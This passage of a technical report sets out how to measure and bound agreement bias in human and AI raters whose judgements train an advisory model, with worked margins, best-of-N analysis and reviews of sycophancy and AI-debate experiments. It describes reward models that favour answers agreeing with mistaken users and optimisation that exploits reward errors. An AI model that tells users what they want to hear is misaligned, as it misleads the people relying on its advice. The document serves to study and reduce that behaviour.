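The gap is much smaller where the raters were furthest from the role of the user, as the conjecture predicts. The difference is larger for mistaken claims about morals or personal relations, where the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But the collections also differ in their questions, their instructions and the models that wrote the answers, and any of these could account for the pattern. And overall, workers who only played the user showed a slightly larger gap than real users did. A proper test would give the same answers to the person who asked and to an independent rater, and compare the two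 Δs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also object to a simple reading of such gaps. Many of the positive gaps came from true claims, where an agreeing answer should win. But they point out that a reward model could still learn from these cases to reward agreement in general.

### Does the reward gap predict behaviour?

Shapira and colleagues tested the link between reward and behaviour on factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise, but says he isn't sure. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether the model is certain. For each prompt, they generated 128 answers, 64 under an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 under an instruction to put accuracy first. They scored all the answers with three public reward models of about 0.4, 3 and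 7 billion parameters.

The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The proportion favouring agreement was similar across question sets and reward models, including the larger ones, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

Next they split the prompts by the sign of this gap and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model. As N grew, the share of sycophantic answers rose on prompts with a positive gap and fell on prompts with a negative gap. Across the full set of prompts, this second model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

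The result supports the theory's prediction about the direction of the change, but it doesn't show that the formulas predict its size, which a margin depends on. The two instructions may also have produced answers that differed in style, and Shapira and colleagues note that a reward model might prefer an encouraging tone to a corrective one for reasons unrelated to agreement. They did not control for length or sentiment. The theory also assumes unlimited comparison data and perfect optimisation, which real training doesn't have.

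### A margin for a constant effect

The simplest case for setting a margin is one in which agreeing answers score higher by a constant Δ and are otherwise like the rest. Each agreeing answer then gets an extra weight of e^(βΔ), so

odds of agreement after training = odds before × e^(βΔ)

Suppose the adviser currently agrees with the reader in 50% of its briefs, and the developer will accept up to 55%. The odds of agreement can then rise from 1 to at most 55/45, or 1.22. The natural logarithm of 1.22 is 0.20, so βΔ can be at most 0.20. In general, the largest acceptable Δ is the difference between the log-odds of the highest acceptable share and the log-odds of the current share, divided by β.

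| β | Largest Δ that keeps agreement at 55% or below | Preference between equally good answers at that Δ | Agreement after training if Δ is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 55 to 45 | 55% |
| 2 | 0.10 | 52.5 to 47.5 | 60% |
| 5 | 0.04 | 51 to 49 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.02 | 50.5 to 49.5 | 88% |

Training reproduces the panel's preference at β = 1 and exaggerates it at higher values of β. A panel that splits 55 to 45 in favour of congenial briefs is within the limit at β = 1, but at β = 5 the limit falls to 0.04 and the same split is five times too large. Checking against the stricter limit would also take about 25 times as many ratings.

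Published figures for uncorrected preferences are well above the stricter margins. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) described pairs of answers by 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. No feature changed the chance of an answer being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and matching the user's beliefs was one of the features that increased it. A change from 50% to 56% is 0.24 in log-odds, which is slightly above the margin at β = 1 and six times the margin at β = 5.

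Two of the three public collections that Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded give larger values. Excluding ties, the log-odds that people preferred the more agreeable answer are about 0.35 in HH-RLHF, 0.36 in Chatbot Arena and 0.10 in Community Alignment. The answers were not equally good, so these aren't estimates of Δ. But if Δ in Chatbot Arena were 0.36, a correction would have to remove 44% of it to pass at β = 1 and 89% to pass at β = 5.

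The largest acceptable βΔ depends on how often the adviser agrees with the reader before training. If that share is only 5%, a βΔ of 0.20 raises it to just 6%, which the developer could reasonably describe as one extra percentage point or as a fifth more agreement. If the developer accepts a rise of 5 points, as in the first example, βΔ can be as high as 0.75. If the developer accepts a rise of one tenth, the same proportional rise as from 50% to 55%, the limit is 0.10. Testers should therefore write down the starting share and the highest acceptable share, not only a value of Δ.

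Only the product of β and the reward matters, so doubling every score has the same effect as doubling β. The table applies to scores in log-odds, but developers often rescale them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, for example, trained with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same prompt and divides each answer's advantage by the spread of scores within the group. If that spread is 0.5, a gap of 0.04 becomes 0.08. Testers should compare the gap with the margin after any such rescaling.

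Many training methods have no single setting that equals β, and pressure can build up as training goes on. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with a language model as the judge. Some judges had a rubric that emphasised a value such as supportiveness or social harmony, and others had one that played the same value down. The rates of inappropriate agreement in the two groups of trained models differed by 0.34 percentage points after 10 steps, 1.07 after 250, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

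At 1,000 steps the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%, a difference of 0.12 in log-odds. That is within a limit of 0.20, but the difference was still growing when training stopped, so a limit has to apply to the full length of the planned training run. The experiment doesn't show how large such effects usually are, because the researchers deliberately picked 20 values likely to make a judge favour sycophancy. With 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

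### Best-of-N selection and the top of the distribution

For best-of-N selection, the margin depends on how far above average the winning score usually is. Suppose that scores follow a normal distribution, that half the answers agree with the reader, and that the agreeing ones score 0.2 standard deviations higher on average. With N = 64, the median winning score is about 2.3 standard deviations above the average of all the answers. At that score, agreeing answers are about e^(0.2 × 2.3), or 1.58, times as common as the others, so the winner agrees with the reader in about 1.58 / 2.58 of cases, or 61%.

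The same approximation gives 55% for N = 4 and about 65% for N = 1,000, so the effect grows slowly with N. To keep agreement at 55% with N = 64, the developer could accept a shift of at most about 0.09 standard deviations.

Both calculations assume that agreement moves the whole distribution of scores by the same amount. If it changes the shape of the distribution, the average gap can be a poor guide. Suppose that agreeing answers have exactly the same average score as the others, but a standard deviation that is 10% larger. Δ is zero, and a test on averages would find nothing wrong. But more of the very highest scores now belong to agreeing answers, and best-of-64 selection picks one about 60% of the time. With normally distributed scores, training multiplies the odds of agreement by

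e^(βΔ + β²(s₁² − s₀²)/2)

where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the agreeing and the other answers. If s₀ is 1 and s₁ is 1.1, a Δ of zero gives 53% agreement at β = 1 and 93% at β = 5. The spread matters more under strong pressure because its term grows with the square of β.

Rare extreme scores can even reverse the direction of the change in agreement. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample in which corrective answers occasionally score very high, so that weak pressure increases agreement and strong pressure reduces it. The opposite case, in which agreeing answers occasionally score very high, is more worrying. If all corrective answers score 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5, the average gap is 0.95 in favour of correction. At β = 1, agreement falls from 50% to 48%. At β = 2, it rises to 97%, and nearly all of the agreeing answers are ones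 that score 5.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) treats the problem of extreme scores more generally, modeling the reward as the true value of an answer plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are relatively common, a model can reach very high rewards without improving its answers, even with the KL penalty. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, training with the penalty improves the answers. Agreement bias probably violates the independence condition, since agreeing with a mistaken user both adds to the error and lowers the true value.

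Training always multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, the ratio of the two average weights. Instead of relying on the average, testers can therefore set the margin as a limit of 0.20 on ln(m₁/m₀) at the β the developer plans to use. When the gap is constant, ln(m₁/m₀) equals βΔ. A small sample may miss the rare, high-scoring answers that matter, however. With 64 agreeing answers per prompt, as in the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, a kind of answer that makes up 1% of agreeing answers will be missing more than half the time. Testers should therefore also run best-of-N selection with a large N and read the answers it selects.

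### No increase over the starting model

A developer may prefer a standard that doesn't involve choosing an acceptable rise, such as the rule by Shapira and colleagues that training should add no sycophancy. Among all the models that meet this condition, they pick the one closest to the normally trained model, again as measured by KL divergence. The penalty on agreeing answers that produces this model is

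λ* = ln(m₁/m₀) / β, or zero if this is negative

If agreeing answers score higher by a constant Δ, then λ* = Δ, and the penalty cancels the gap exactly. Otherwise the right penalty depends on β. In the example with the rare high scorers, it is zero at β = 1 and 1.70 at β = 2, so a developer who tunes the penalty in a short pilot run and then trains harder will be using the wrong penalty.

A separate penalty for each question is impractical, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all questions, which holds agreement steady only on average. Suppose the gap is 0.4 on questions about traffic and zero on questions about shops, with equal numbers of each and agreement starting at 50%. At β = 1, a single penalty of 0.2 keeps the average at 50%, but agreement rises to 55% on traffic and falls to 45% on shops. They did not train a model with the penalty, but they cite an earlier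 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted an agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

A margin of "no increase" allows no positive gap, and no finite sample can prove that a gap is exactly zero, so testers would still need a small tolerance or a correction that aims slightly below zero. But the margin would let a model that starts out sycophantic, as some do, stay that way. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 existing models the same test messages, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%.

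### Bias-bounded evaluation

Another standard limits how often a score may change by more than a set amount. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) develops it for language models that act as judges. A tester chooses a tolerance τ and a small failure probability. The judge meets the standard if an irrelevant change to an answer moves the scores by more than τ with at most that probability.

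To apply the standard, the tester has the judge score a batch of answers, then many copies of the batch in which one answer differs in an irrelevant way, such as its formatting. The tester measures the typical change in the scores, and the procedure then shrinks all the scores towards a central value and adds random noise. On a benchmark of 500 questions with four judge models, Feuer and colleagues met the standard with a failure probability of 1%, and the new scores had a 61–99% correlation with the originals. Their abstract gives τ as 0.5, but the description of their settings gives 0.05, so readers should check which value applies before using it.

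In principle, testers could apply this method to prior agreement by switching a brief's conclusion and changing nothing else. Feuer and colleagues measured sensitivity to formatting and to factors outside the scoring rubric, but did not test agreement with a user. Their guarantee covers only the batch and kind of change tested, plus any unknown bias no larger than the one measured.

For a training signal, the guarantee is weaker than it looks, because most of the protection comes from shrinking the scores. The theorem sets a maximum for the noise but no minimum. With a failure probability of 1%, it requires τ to be more than 14 times the typical change in score when the conclusion is switched. If that change is 0.4 points and τ is 0.5, the tester has to shrink all the scores to less than a tenth of their original spread.

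Shrinking the scores reduces the effects of agreement and quality by the same factor, so the bias remains just as large relative to quality. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, which shrinking preserves. GRPO divides the scores by their spread, which largely undoes the shrinking. In the exponential formula, shrinking the scores to a tenth is the same as reducing β to a tenth, which a developer could do directly. The noise doesn't help either, because it doesn't change the average gap between congenial and uncongenial advice.

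Limiting how often a large effect occurs is still useful when effects cancel out in the average. Suppose again that a correction leaves an effect of +0.6, now in log-odds, among people with strong views on the congestion charge and −0.6 among those with weak views. If the reward model can tell the two groups apart, then at β = 5 the adviser will agree with the first group 95% of the time and with the second 5% of the time. A margin on the share of questions or readers with a Δ above some limit would detect this.

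The effect that remains after a correction can differ between subjects. *One Bias After Another* (2026) looked for a direction inside each of five reward models that separates agreement with a user's suggested answer from disagreement, then removed it and measured how often a model that had favoured the right answer gave in to a user's wrong suggestion. For one model, the correction reduced this rate from 50.0% to 36.2% on general knowledge questions but increased it from 75.6% to 88.7% on mathematics questions. For another, it reduced the rate from 36.5% to 16.0% on one set of questions but only from 25.2% to 22.3% on mathematics. Testers should therefore apply the margin to each subject separately.

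### Weighting the limit by harm

All these standards treat every agreeing answer as equally harmful. A developer may want a stricter limit where a wrong answer does more damage, and can derive that limit from the size of the harm. Suppose the city's adviser gets two kinds of question about the congestion charge. Shopkeepers ask whether their deliveries will cost more, and a wrong answer that agrees with their fears leads to some needless planning. Clinics ask whether their patients are exempt, and a wrong answer that agrees with their assumption leads to missed appointments, which the testers count as ten times as harmful as the needless planning.

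Suppose the adviser agrees with mistaken users half the time before training, and agreeing with a mistaken clinic is given ten times the weight of agreeing with a mistaken shopkeeper. If the developer accepts the same expected extra harm on both kinds of question, and agreement with mistaken shopkeepers may rise by 5 percentage points, agreement with mistaken clinics may rise by only 0.5. The limit on βΔ is then 0.20 for the shopkeepers' questions and 0.02 for the clinics'. These numbers are invented, and the weight of ten is a judgement that the testers should make openly.

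The evidence is mixed on whether raters are more careful when more is at stake. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how consequential each user's claim was. Between the least and the most consequential claims, people's preference for the more agreeable answer rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena, fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF, and stayed near zero in Community Alignment. A developer who used ratings like those from Chatbot Arena would have the largest bias on the most consequential claims, where the limit on the remaining effect is tightest.

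By the same reasoning, testers should set a smaller margin for the agreement effect on wrong advice than on right advice if they think it is more dangerous for a model to confirm mistakes than to withhold unwelcome truths.

A harm-weighted limit can be too small to verify in practice. At β = 5, the limit for the clinics' questions is a Δ of 0.004, a preference of 50.1 to 49.9, and no affordable panel could confirm that the remaining effect is that small. The developer would do better to reduce the optimisation pressure on such questions, or to leave the panel's ratings of them out of the training data and reward the adviser for matching the city's published list of exemptions.

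## Testing with questions whose answers are known

Testers can measure all four acceptance rates directly by using questions with known answers, because they know which briefs are right and the evaluators do not. But a poor choice of questions, or a poor record of people's views, can make an agreement effect appear where there is none or hide a real one.

### Setting up the test

Suppose the testers have records from cities that already charge drivers. In one city, buses ran faster after the charge began, and in another, shops in the centre lost customers (both facts are invented). For each fact, the testers write two briefs of similar length and style, one reporting it correctly and one claiming the opposite. The same brief may agree with one reader's prior view and contradict another's.

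| What happened | What the brief claims | For a supporter of the charge | For an opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buses ran faster | They ran faster | Congenial, right | Uncongenial, right |
| Buses ran faster | They did not | Uncongenial, wrong | Congenial, wrong |
| Shops lost customers | They lost customers | Uncongenial, right | Congenial, right |
| Shops lost customers | They did not | Congenial, wrong | Uncongenial, wrong |

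The testers need equal numbers of true facts for and against the charge. If every fact favoured the charge, supporters would find all the right briefs congenial and opponents would find them uncongenial. If the supporters also happened to be better informed, they would accept more of these briefs, and the testers would mistake their knowledge for an agreement effect. With equal numbers on each side, better-informed people accept more right briefs of both kinds, and the difference cancels out.

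The test then has five steps:

1. Try out the questions on people similar to the evaluators. Keep those on which supporters and opponents tend to disagree, and drop those that nearly everyone gets right.
2. Ask each evaluator what she thinks of the charge and how strongly. Then ask for her first answer to each question and her confidence in it.
3. Give her one brief on each question, chosen at random, with as many right briefs as wrong ones overall. Apply the correction to a random half of the panel.
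4. Record whether she accepts the brief's claim, without telling her whether it was right.
5. Compute CR, CW, UR and UW with and without the correction, for the whole panel and separately for people with strong and weak views.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) give a good example of the first step in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* They wrote 30 two-choice questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, and tested them on 90 students. Average accuracy was 47%, and half of the questions fell between 38% and 58%, though one had 19% and another 88%. In the experiment that followed, they told participants not to look anything up and included a few very easy questions to identify people who weren't paying attention. One of the 140 participants in the first experiment admitted to using an outside source, and others may have done so without admitting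 it.

Their results also show why evaluators should get no feedback in step 4. When participants learned after each conversation whether their answer was right, they followed a reliable AI adviser 67% of the time and an unreliable one 21% of the time. Without feedback, an adviser that was always wrong persuaded them in 48% of cases, and one that was always right persuaded them in 38%. People who rate policy briefs never find out whether they were right, so giving them feedback in the test would make them more discerning than they are when they produce the training signal.

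Researchers often measure reliance on AI with only two of the four rates. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), for example, counts how often people accept right and wrong advice when it conflicts with their first decision, which gives UR and UW but not CR or CW. A test limited to those cases cannot show an agreement effect. For data without a recorded first decision, the same paper infers acceptance by comparing people who saw the advice with a control group, and counts any movement away from the advice as zero. Testers who use this method should keep the negative values. If opponents of the charge move further against it after reading a brief that favours it, counting their reaction as zero makes the agreement effect look smaller than it is.

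### A single adviser and a debate on COVID-19 claims

The experiment by Rahman and colleagues comes close to this design. They surveyed 650 people on the recruitment site Prolific and selected 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks were ineffective. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had already checked against journal articles, for example that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The researchers removed claims that were vague or dated, or whose wording gave the answer away, first using the language model GPT-4o and then reading the claims themselves.

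Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident she was, then discussed it with AI advisers for three rounds and answered again. In one condition, a single adviser argued for an answer assigned at random. In the other, two advisers argued for opposite answers. Every adviser was GPT-4o and could cite both reliable and misleading web pages, while the judges saw only the advisers' arguments. Each condition had 448 sessions.

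The judges' accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with a debate. Among mainstream judges, accuracy fell from 63.4% to 56.0% with a single adviser and rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with a debate. Sceptics improved from 59.3% to 64.3% with a single adviser and from 62.0% to 69.0% with a debate, and the difference between their two final scores could be due to chance (p = 0.2).

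Some of debate's advantage may come from practice and from how the judges were selected. The judges did the single-adviser sessions first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The judges' first answers were about equally accurate in the two conditions, so the selected group was probably not much better informed, but it may have been more careful.

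Rahman and colleagues report how accurate the judges were in each of four cases, with the single adviser either right or wrong and either agreeing or disagreeing with the judge's first answer. The four acceptance rates can be calculated from these figures, because a judge who gives a wrong final answer after hearing a wrong adviser has accepted the advice.

| | All judges | Mainstream | Sceptics |
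|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial right (CR) | 89.6% | 91.2% | 88.1% |
| Congenial wrong (CW) | 81.1% | 90.7% | 72.3% |
| Uncongenial right (UR) | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Uncongenial wrong (UW) | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Agreement effect, right advice | +14.9 | +13.7 | +16.0 |
| Agreement effect, wrong advice | +30.4 | +30.2 | +33.2 |
| Discrimination, congenial advice | 8.5 | 0.5 | 15.8 |
| Discrimination, uncongenial advice | 24.0 | 17.0 | 33.0 |

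Judges accepted right advice 24 points more often than wrong advice when it contradicted their first answer, but only 8.5 points more often when it agreed. Mainstream judges accepted about 91% of the advice that agreed with them, whether it was right or wrong. Agreement had almost the same effect in both groups, but the single adviser reduced accuracy in one and raised it in the other because mainstream judges were more willing to accept wrong advice.

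The debate made judges more accurate mainly by stopping them from being talked out of right answers. It did not make them less attached to their first answers. Mainstream judges changed their answer in 24.1% of debates and in 38.3% of sessions with a single adviser. Based on the published figures, they kept 87% of their right first answers after a debate and 64% after hearing a single adviser. For wrong first answers, the rates were 57% and 58%.

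In a debate, a judge who accepts one side also rejects the other, so UR is 100% minus CW, and UW is 100% minus CR. For mainstream judges, this gives an agreement effect of 43 points and a discrimination of 30 points, both higher than with a single adviser. A tester who looked only at the agreement effect would conclude that debate had made these judges worse.

### Causes that imitate an agreement effect

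The rates in the table probably overstate the bias, because Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned the adviser's side but could not randomly assign the judge's prior view, which was her first answer. The claims she got right at first, which tend to be easier, therefore fell into different categories from the claims she got wrong.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose a panel has no agreement bias and answers equal numbers of easy and hard questions. On easy questions, 90% of first answers are right, and evaluators later accept 90% of right briefs and 20% of wrong ones. On hard questions, 30% of first answers are right, and evaluators accept 60% of right briefs and 50% of wrong ones. Three quarters of the congenial right briefs then concern easy questions, but only one eighth of the uncongenial right briefs do. The acceptance rate is therefore 82.5% for congenial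 right briefs (CR) and 63.75% for uncongenial right briefs (UR), an apparent agreement effect of about 19 points. The effect is the same size for wrong briefs, with evaluators accepting 46.25% of congenial ones and 27.5% of uncongenial ones.

Testers can avoid this by asking each evaluator for her general view of the charge before she sees any questions, classifying briefs by that view, and then comparing supporters and opponents on the same brief, so that the question is equally difficult for both. To also compare each evaluator's answers with one another, they need pairs of equally difficult questions.

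*The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses such pairs to study logical arguments. In one argument of each pair, the conclusion is either believable and valid or unbelievable and invalid. In the other, believability and validity conflict. A response counts as biased if someone judges the first argument correctly and the second incorrectly. Someone who guesses will do this on about a quarter of the pairs, so testers who copy the method should subtract the number of pairs with the opposite pattern from the number of biased responses.

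Another drawback of using the first answer to measure the prior is that it reflects what the judge knows as well as what she would like to be true. In this experiment, 60% of the congenial advice was right but only 37% of the uncongenial advice was, so a judge who trusted congenial advice more was partly responding to a real difference in accuracy.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, separated the effect of people's preferences from that of their prior beliefs. He asked people for their median estimate of a figure, the value they think the truth is equally likely to be above or below. A source then told them that their estimate was too high or too low, and they judged whether the source was truthful. By their own estimate, the two messages were equally likely to be true, so a reasoner who follows Bayes' rule learns nothing about the source from either one. If people put more trust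 in the message that suits their politics, their preferences must be influencing them. Thaler found this pattern on several subjects, including immigration, crime, climate change and gun laws.

The congestion panel could work the same way. An opponent who thinks buses in another city probably ran 6% faster after a charge would read either that the true figure is higher or that it is lower. If she believes the second message more often, prior knowledge cannot explain the difference. This test measures the effect of preferences but not of prior beliefs, which the training signal would also pick up, so testers should treat the result as a minimum estimate of the bias.

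Even the finding that judges discriminate worse on congenial advice is less certain than the gap between 8.5 and 24 points suggests. *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning* explains the relevant theory, signal detection, which separates sensitivity (how well someone can tell strong items from weak ones) from the threshold an item must pass before they say yes. People with the same sensitivity can have different thresholds, and a low threshold shrinks the percentage-point difference between how often someone accepts strong items and weak ones, because most items of both kinds pass.

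Suppose right briefs seem stronger than wrong ones by half a standard deviation, whichever side they take, but a judge sets a lower threshold for accepting congenial briefs. If we choose thresholds that match the average acceptance rates in the experiment, she accepts 90.7% of right briefs and 79.4% of wrong ones when they are congenial, and 72.3% and 53.7% when they are uncongenial. The difference is 11.3 points for congenial briefs and 18.6 for uncongenial ones, so she seems better at telling right from wrong when the briefs are uncongenial, even though her ability is the same in both cases.

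*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes the same problem in research on logic. Dube and co-authors had suggested that beliefs might only appear to affect people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments because researchers used the wrong statistical model. On the signal detection scale, Rahman and colleagues' judges separated right from wrong advice by 0.38 standard deviations when it was congenial and by 0.65 when it was not. This difference is about one standard error, so it could easily be chance, whereas the agreement effects are much larger than their standard errors. Testers should therefore report discrimination on both scales, especially when acceptance rates are above 80%.

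### Debate with 507 people as judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured prior views separately from first answers in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that most people know little about, such as nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each subject they wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten narrower questions, each with a true and a false answer. For example, someone who believes that nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is likely to believe that the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, rather than banning such flights. People's general beliefs matched their first answers to the narrower questions 67% of the time.

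The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions. Each judged only one question, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect how they judged another. Two copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 debated, each taking three turns of up to 100 words, or a single copy argued for one answer. The researchers also ran the test with language models as judges, instructed to hold the true or the false general belief. The table gives accuracy before and after the intervention, and the difference in accuracy between judges with true and false beliefs.

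| Judge and method | True prior belief | False prior belief | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 61.7 → 70.2% | 20.0 → 44.4% | 41.3 → 57.6% | 41.7 → 25.8 |
| People, single adviser | 60.4 → 58.3% | 37.5 → 34.4% | 51.3 → 48.8% | 22.9 → 24.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 91.4 → 93.4% | 13.1 → 8.1% | 52.3 → 50.8% | 78.3 → 85.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, single adviser | 92.0 → 75.0% | 11.0 → 21.0% | 51.5 → 48.0% | 81.0 → 54.0 |
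| GPT-5.2, debate | 86.4 → 99.5% | 16.7 → 5.6% | 51.5 → 52.5% | 69.7 → 93.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 97.0 → 100% | 3.5 → 20.2% | 50.3 → 60.1% | 93.4 → 79.8 |

Among human judges, the debate raised average accuracy (p = 0.028) and reduced the gap, mostly by correcting those who started with a false belief. About 21% of judges switched from a wrong answer to the right one, and 4% switched the other way. With a single adviser, the figures were 20% and 22.5%, so the changes roughly cancelled out. Judges who heard a single adviser still became more confident, going from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale, so confidence is a poor substitute for checking their answers.

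The p-value makes the gain from debate look more certain than it is. The debate group began at 41.3% accuracy, well below the single-adviser group and below chance, so its score would probably have risen somewhat even if debate had no effect. The two groups' final scores differ by 8.9 points, with a standard error of about 7.6. Judges with false beliefs also remained below 50% after the debate.

In the cross-subject version, judges watched a debate on one question and then answered a different question on the same subject. They scored 58.4%, close to the score for the debated question but not reliably better than chance.

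Carro and colleagues also tested joint judgement, one of the four corrections. After watching a debate, people discussed it in groups of two to four with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy had risen from 52.0% to 63.0% after the debate. After the discussion it was 62.2%, but their confidence had risen by another 5 points. A majority vote among three people who had seen the same debate worked better, with accuracy rising from 43.1% to 62.5%. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from existing data, so the voters never influenced each other.

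Testers should avoid copying one limitation of this design. The true general belief always went with the true specific answer, so the right answer was always congenial to judges with a true belief and uncongenial to judges with a false one. The gap is therefore between different people, and those who already know the truth about fusion may also be better at judging arguments about it. Using two kinds of fact, as in the congestion example, avoids this problem.

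### How a flat average hides a widening gap

The results for the model judges show why testers should look at each group separately. Claude Sonnet 4's average accuracy hardly changed with the debate, going from 52.3% to 50.8%. But judges with a true belief became slightly more accurate and judges with a false belief slightly less, so the gap between the two groups widened by 7 points. Neither change is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.50 and 0.13), but the pattern is probably real because it recurred in all seven of the researchers' experiments with panels of models.

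The GPT-5.2 results are clearer evidence. The model's average moved by only one point, from 51.5% to 52.5%, which could easily be chance. But judges that started with true beliefs gained 13 points and judges that started with false beliefs lost 11, so the gap between them grew from 70 to 94 points. Both changes were statistically significant (p < 0.001). The debate pushed the model further towards whatever it already believed. This doesn't happen with every judge model, because debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro whether its starting belief was true or false.

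The single adviser reduced Claude Sonnet 4's gap from 81 to 54 points. Accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among judges with true beliefs, which accounts for 17 of the 27 points. The other 10 came from the remaining judges, whose accuracy rose from 11% to 21%. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time, so a judge who deferred to it would move towards 50% accuracy whatever she believed. Complete deference would reduce the gap to zero but leave accuracy at 50%. A tester who ranked the two methods by the remaining gap would prefer the single adviser, although it left average accuracy lower than the debate did.

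These results are weak evidence about how people behave. The prompt told the models to answer from an assigned perspective but also to change their minds if the debate gave strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may see these instructions as conflicting. A model that sticks to a false belief may be following the first instruction rather than evaluating evidence badly. But the results show directly how a summary figure can mislead, and a developer who uses models as judges would face the same problem.

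### Questions the evaluators may already have seen

A test with known answers is useful only if the evaluators don't know those answers. With human evaluators, using unfamiliar topics solves most of this problem. Across their human experiments, Carro and colleagues found that first answers were right 48.5% of the time, about as often as guesses.

Language models used as judges may have seen the answers in their training data. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85% of the time before it saw the debate, and Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time. Such a model could reject wrong advice from memory, and testers would wrongly credit the correction. Testers therefore need facts that were not public when the model was trained, such as unpublished traffic counts from the city's own sensors. They can measure how much each judge already knows by asking it the questions without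 any advice.

If a model writes the briefs, it may be able to tell which answer is right and argue less convincingly for the other, or it may make both briefs so cautious that they hardly disagree. Carro and colleagues tried to prevent this by requiring each debater to argue consistently from the true or the false general belief. Testers should still have people who don't know the answers check that the briefs for wrong answers are as persuasive as those for right ones.

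The testers must also be sure of their answers. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from reliable sources, but no specialist checked them. One general statement they labeled true is that 3D printing has enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. If an evaluator rejects the claim for a good reason, the test counts the rejection as an error.

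The proportions of right and wrong answers matter too. Rahman and colleagues also tested models as judges of climate claims, of which 146 were true and 37 were false. A judge that labelled every claim true would have scored about 80%.

The order of the arguments can have a larger effect than the correction. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders. Accuracy among three small open models with assigned beliefs was much higher when the argument for the right answer came first. Gemma judges with a true belief were right 72% of the time in that order and 20% in the other. If testers always put the argument the judge already agrees with first, they would mistake the effect of order for an effect of agreement. They can prevent this by randomising the order, and should also report the results for each order, because an average over both hides how unreliable such a judge is.

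### From factual claims to policy advice

All these experiments tested claims that are true or false, but the city wants to know whether to introduce a charge. A correction that works on factual claims may not work on a policy decision.

One reason is that people may hold weaker views on the test questions. Carro and colleagues point out that the subjects people feel most strongly about, such as polarised political issues, often have no verifiable answer. They chose unfamiliar subjects partly to see whether debate works when prior beliefs are weak. Rahman and colleagues used a subject on which people have stronger views, and found signs that the strength of those views matters. After a debate, judges with low confidence in a wrong first answer corrected it 61.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% for highly confident judges. A panel that mostly guesses about bus speeds abroad may be easy to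 correct, but the same people may hold firm views on a charge on their own street.

Evaluators may also think differently about factual and subjective questions. They know that a factual claim has a right answer and that they could be wrong, which may make them more careful. A subjective question, such as whether cleaner air is worth the lost trade, has no such answer. Carro and colleagues say that debates on subjective questions could show whether people's beliefs shift, but not whether their judgement improves. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness. Rahman and colleagues also leave open whether their results apply outside verifiable claims.

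The argument for applying these results to policy briefs is that briefs consist largely of factual claims. An opponent who notices a gap in a survey only when it supports the charge is misjudging evidence, and a known-answer item can expose the same habit. A failure is more informative than a pass, because if a correction fails on these items, testers have little reason to expect it to work on whole briefs, where people's views are stronger and the standards less clear.

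The test items also have to be long enough for the correction to work as it would in practice. When testers hide the conclusion of a policy brief, the evaluator still has several pages of evidence to read. If the item is a single sentence saying that buses ran faster, hiding the claim leaves nothing to read. Each factual claim should therefore appear in a brief with a survey, some reasoning and a conclusion, and the evaluator should judge both how well the evidence supports the conclusion and whether she accepts it.

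Testers can directly check part of the carry-over from factual claims to policy advice, because the paired calculation from supporters' and opponents' ratings gives Δ for both. In an invented example on the 1 to 7 scale, a correction reduces Δ from 1.2 points to 0.2 on known-answer items, but only from 1.8 to 0.9 on briefs that recommend for or against the charge. The testers should then compare 0.9, not 0.2, with the margin and look for the part of the policy briefs on which the correction fails.

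The testers could also add items of intermediate difficulty, such as whether another city's charge raised more money than it cost to run, and see where the correction starts to weaken. They can measure how well the panel tells right claims about buses and shops from wrong ones by counting how often it accepts each, but they have nothing to count for a brief that weighs a clinic's cleaner air against a shopkeeper's lost trade.

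## Testing with questions that are answered later

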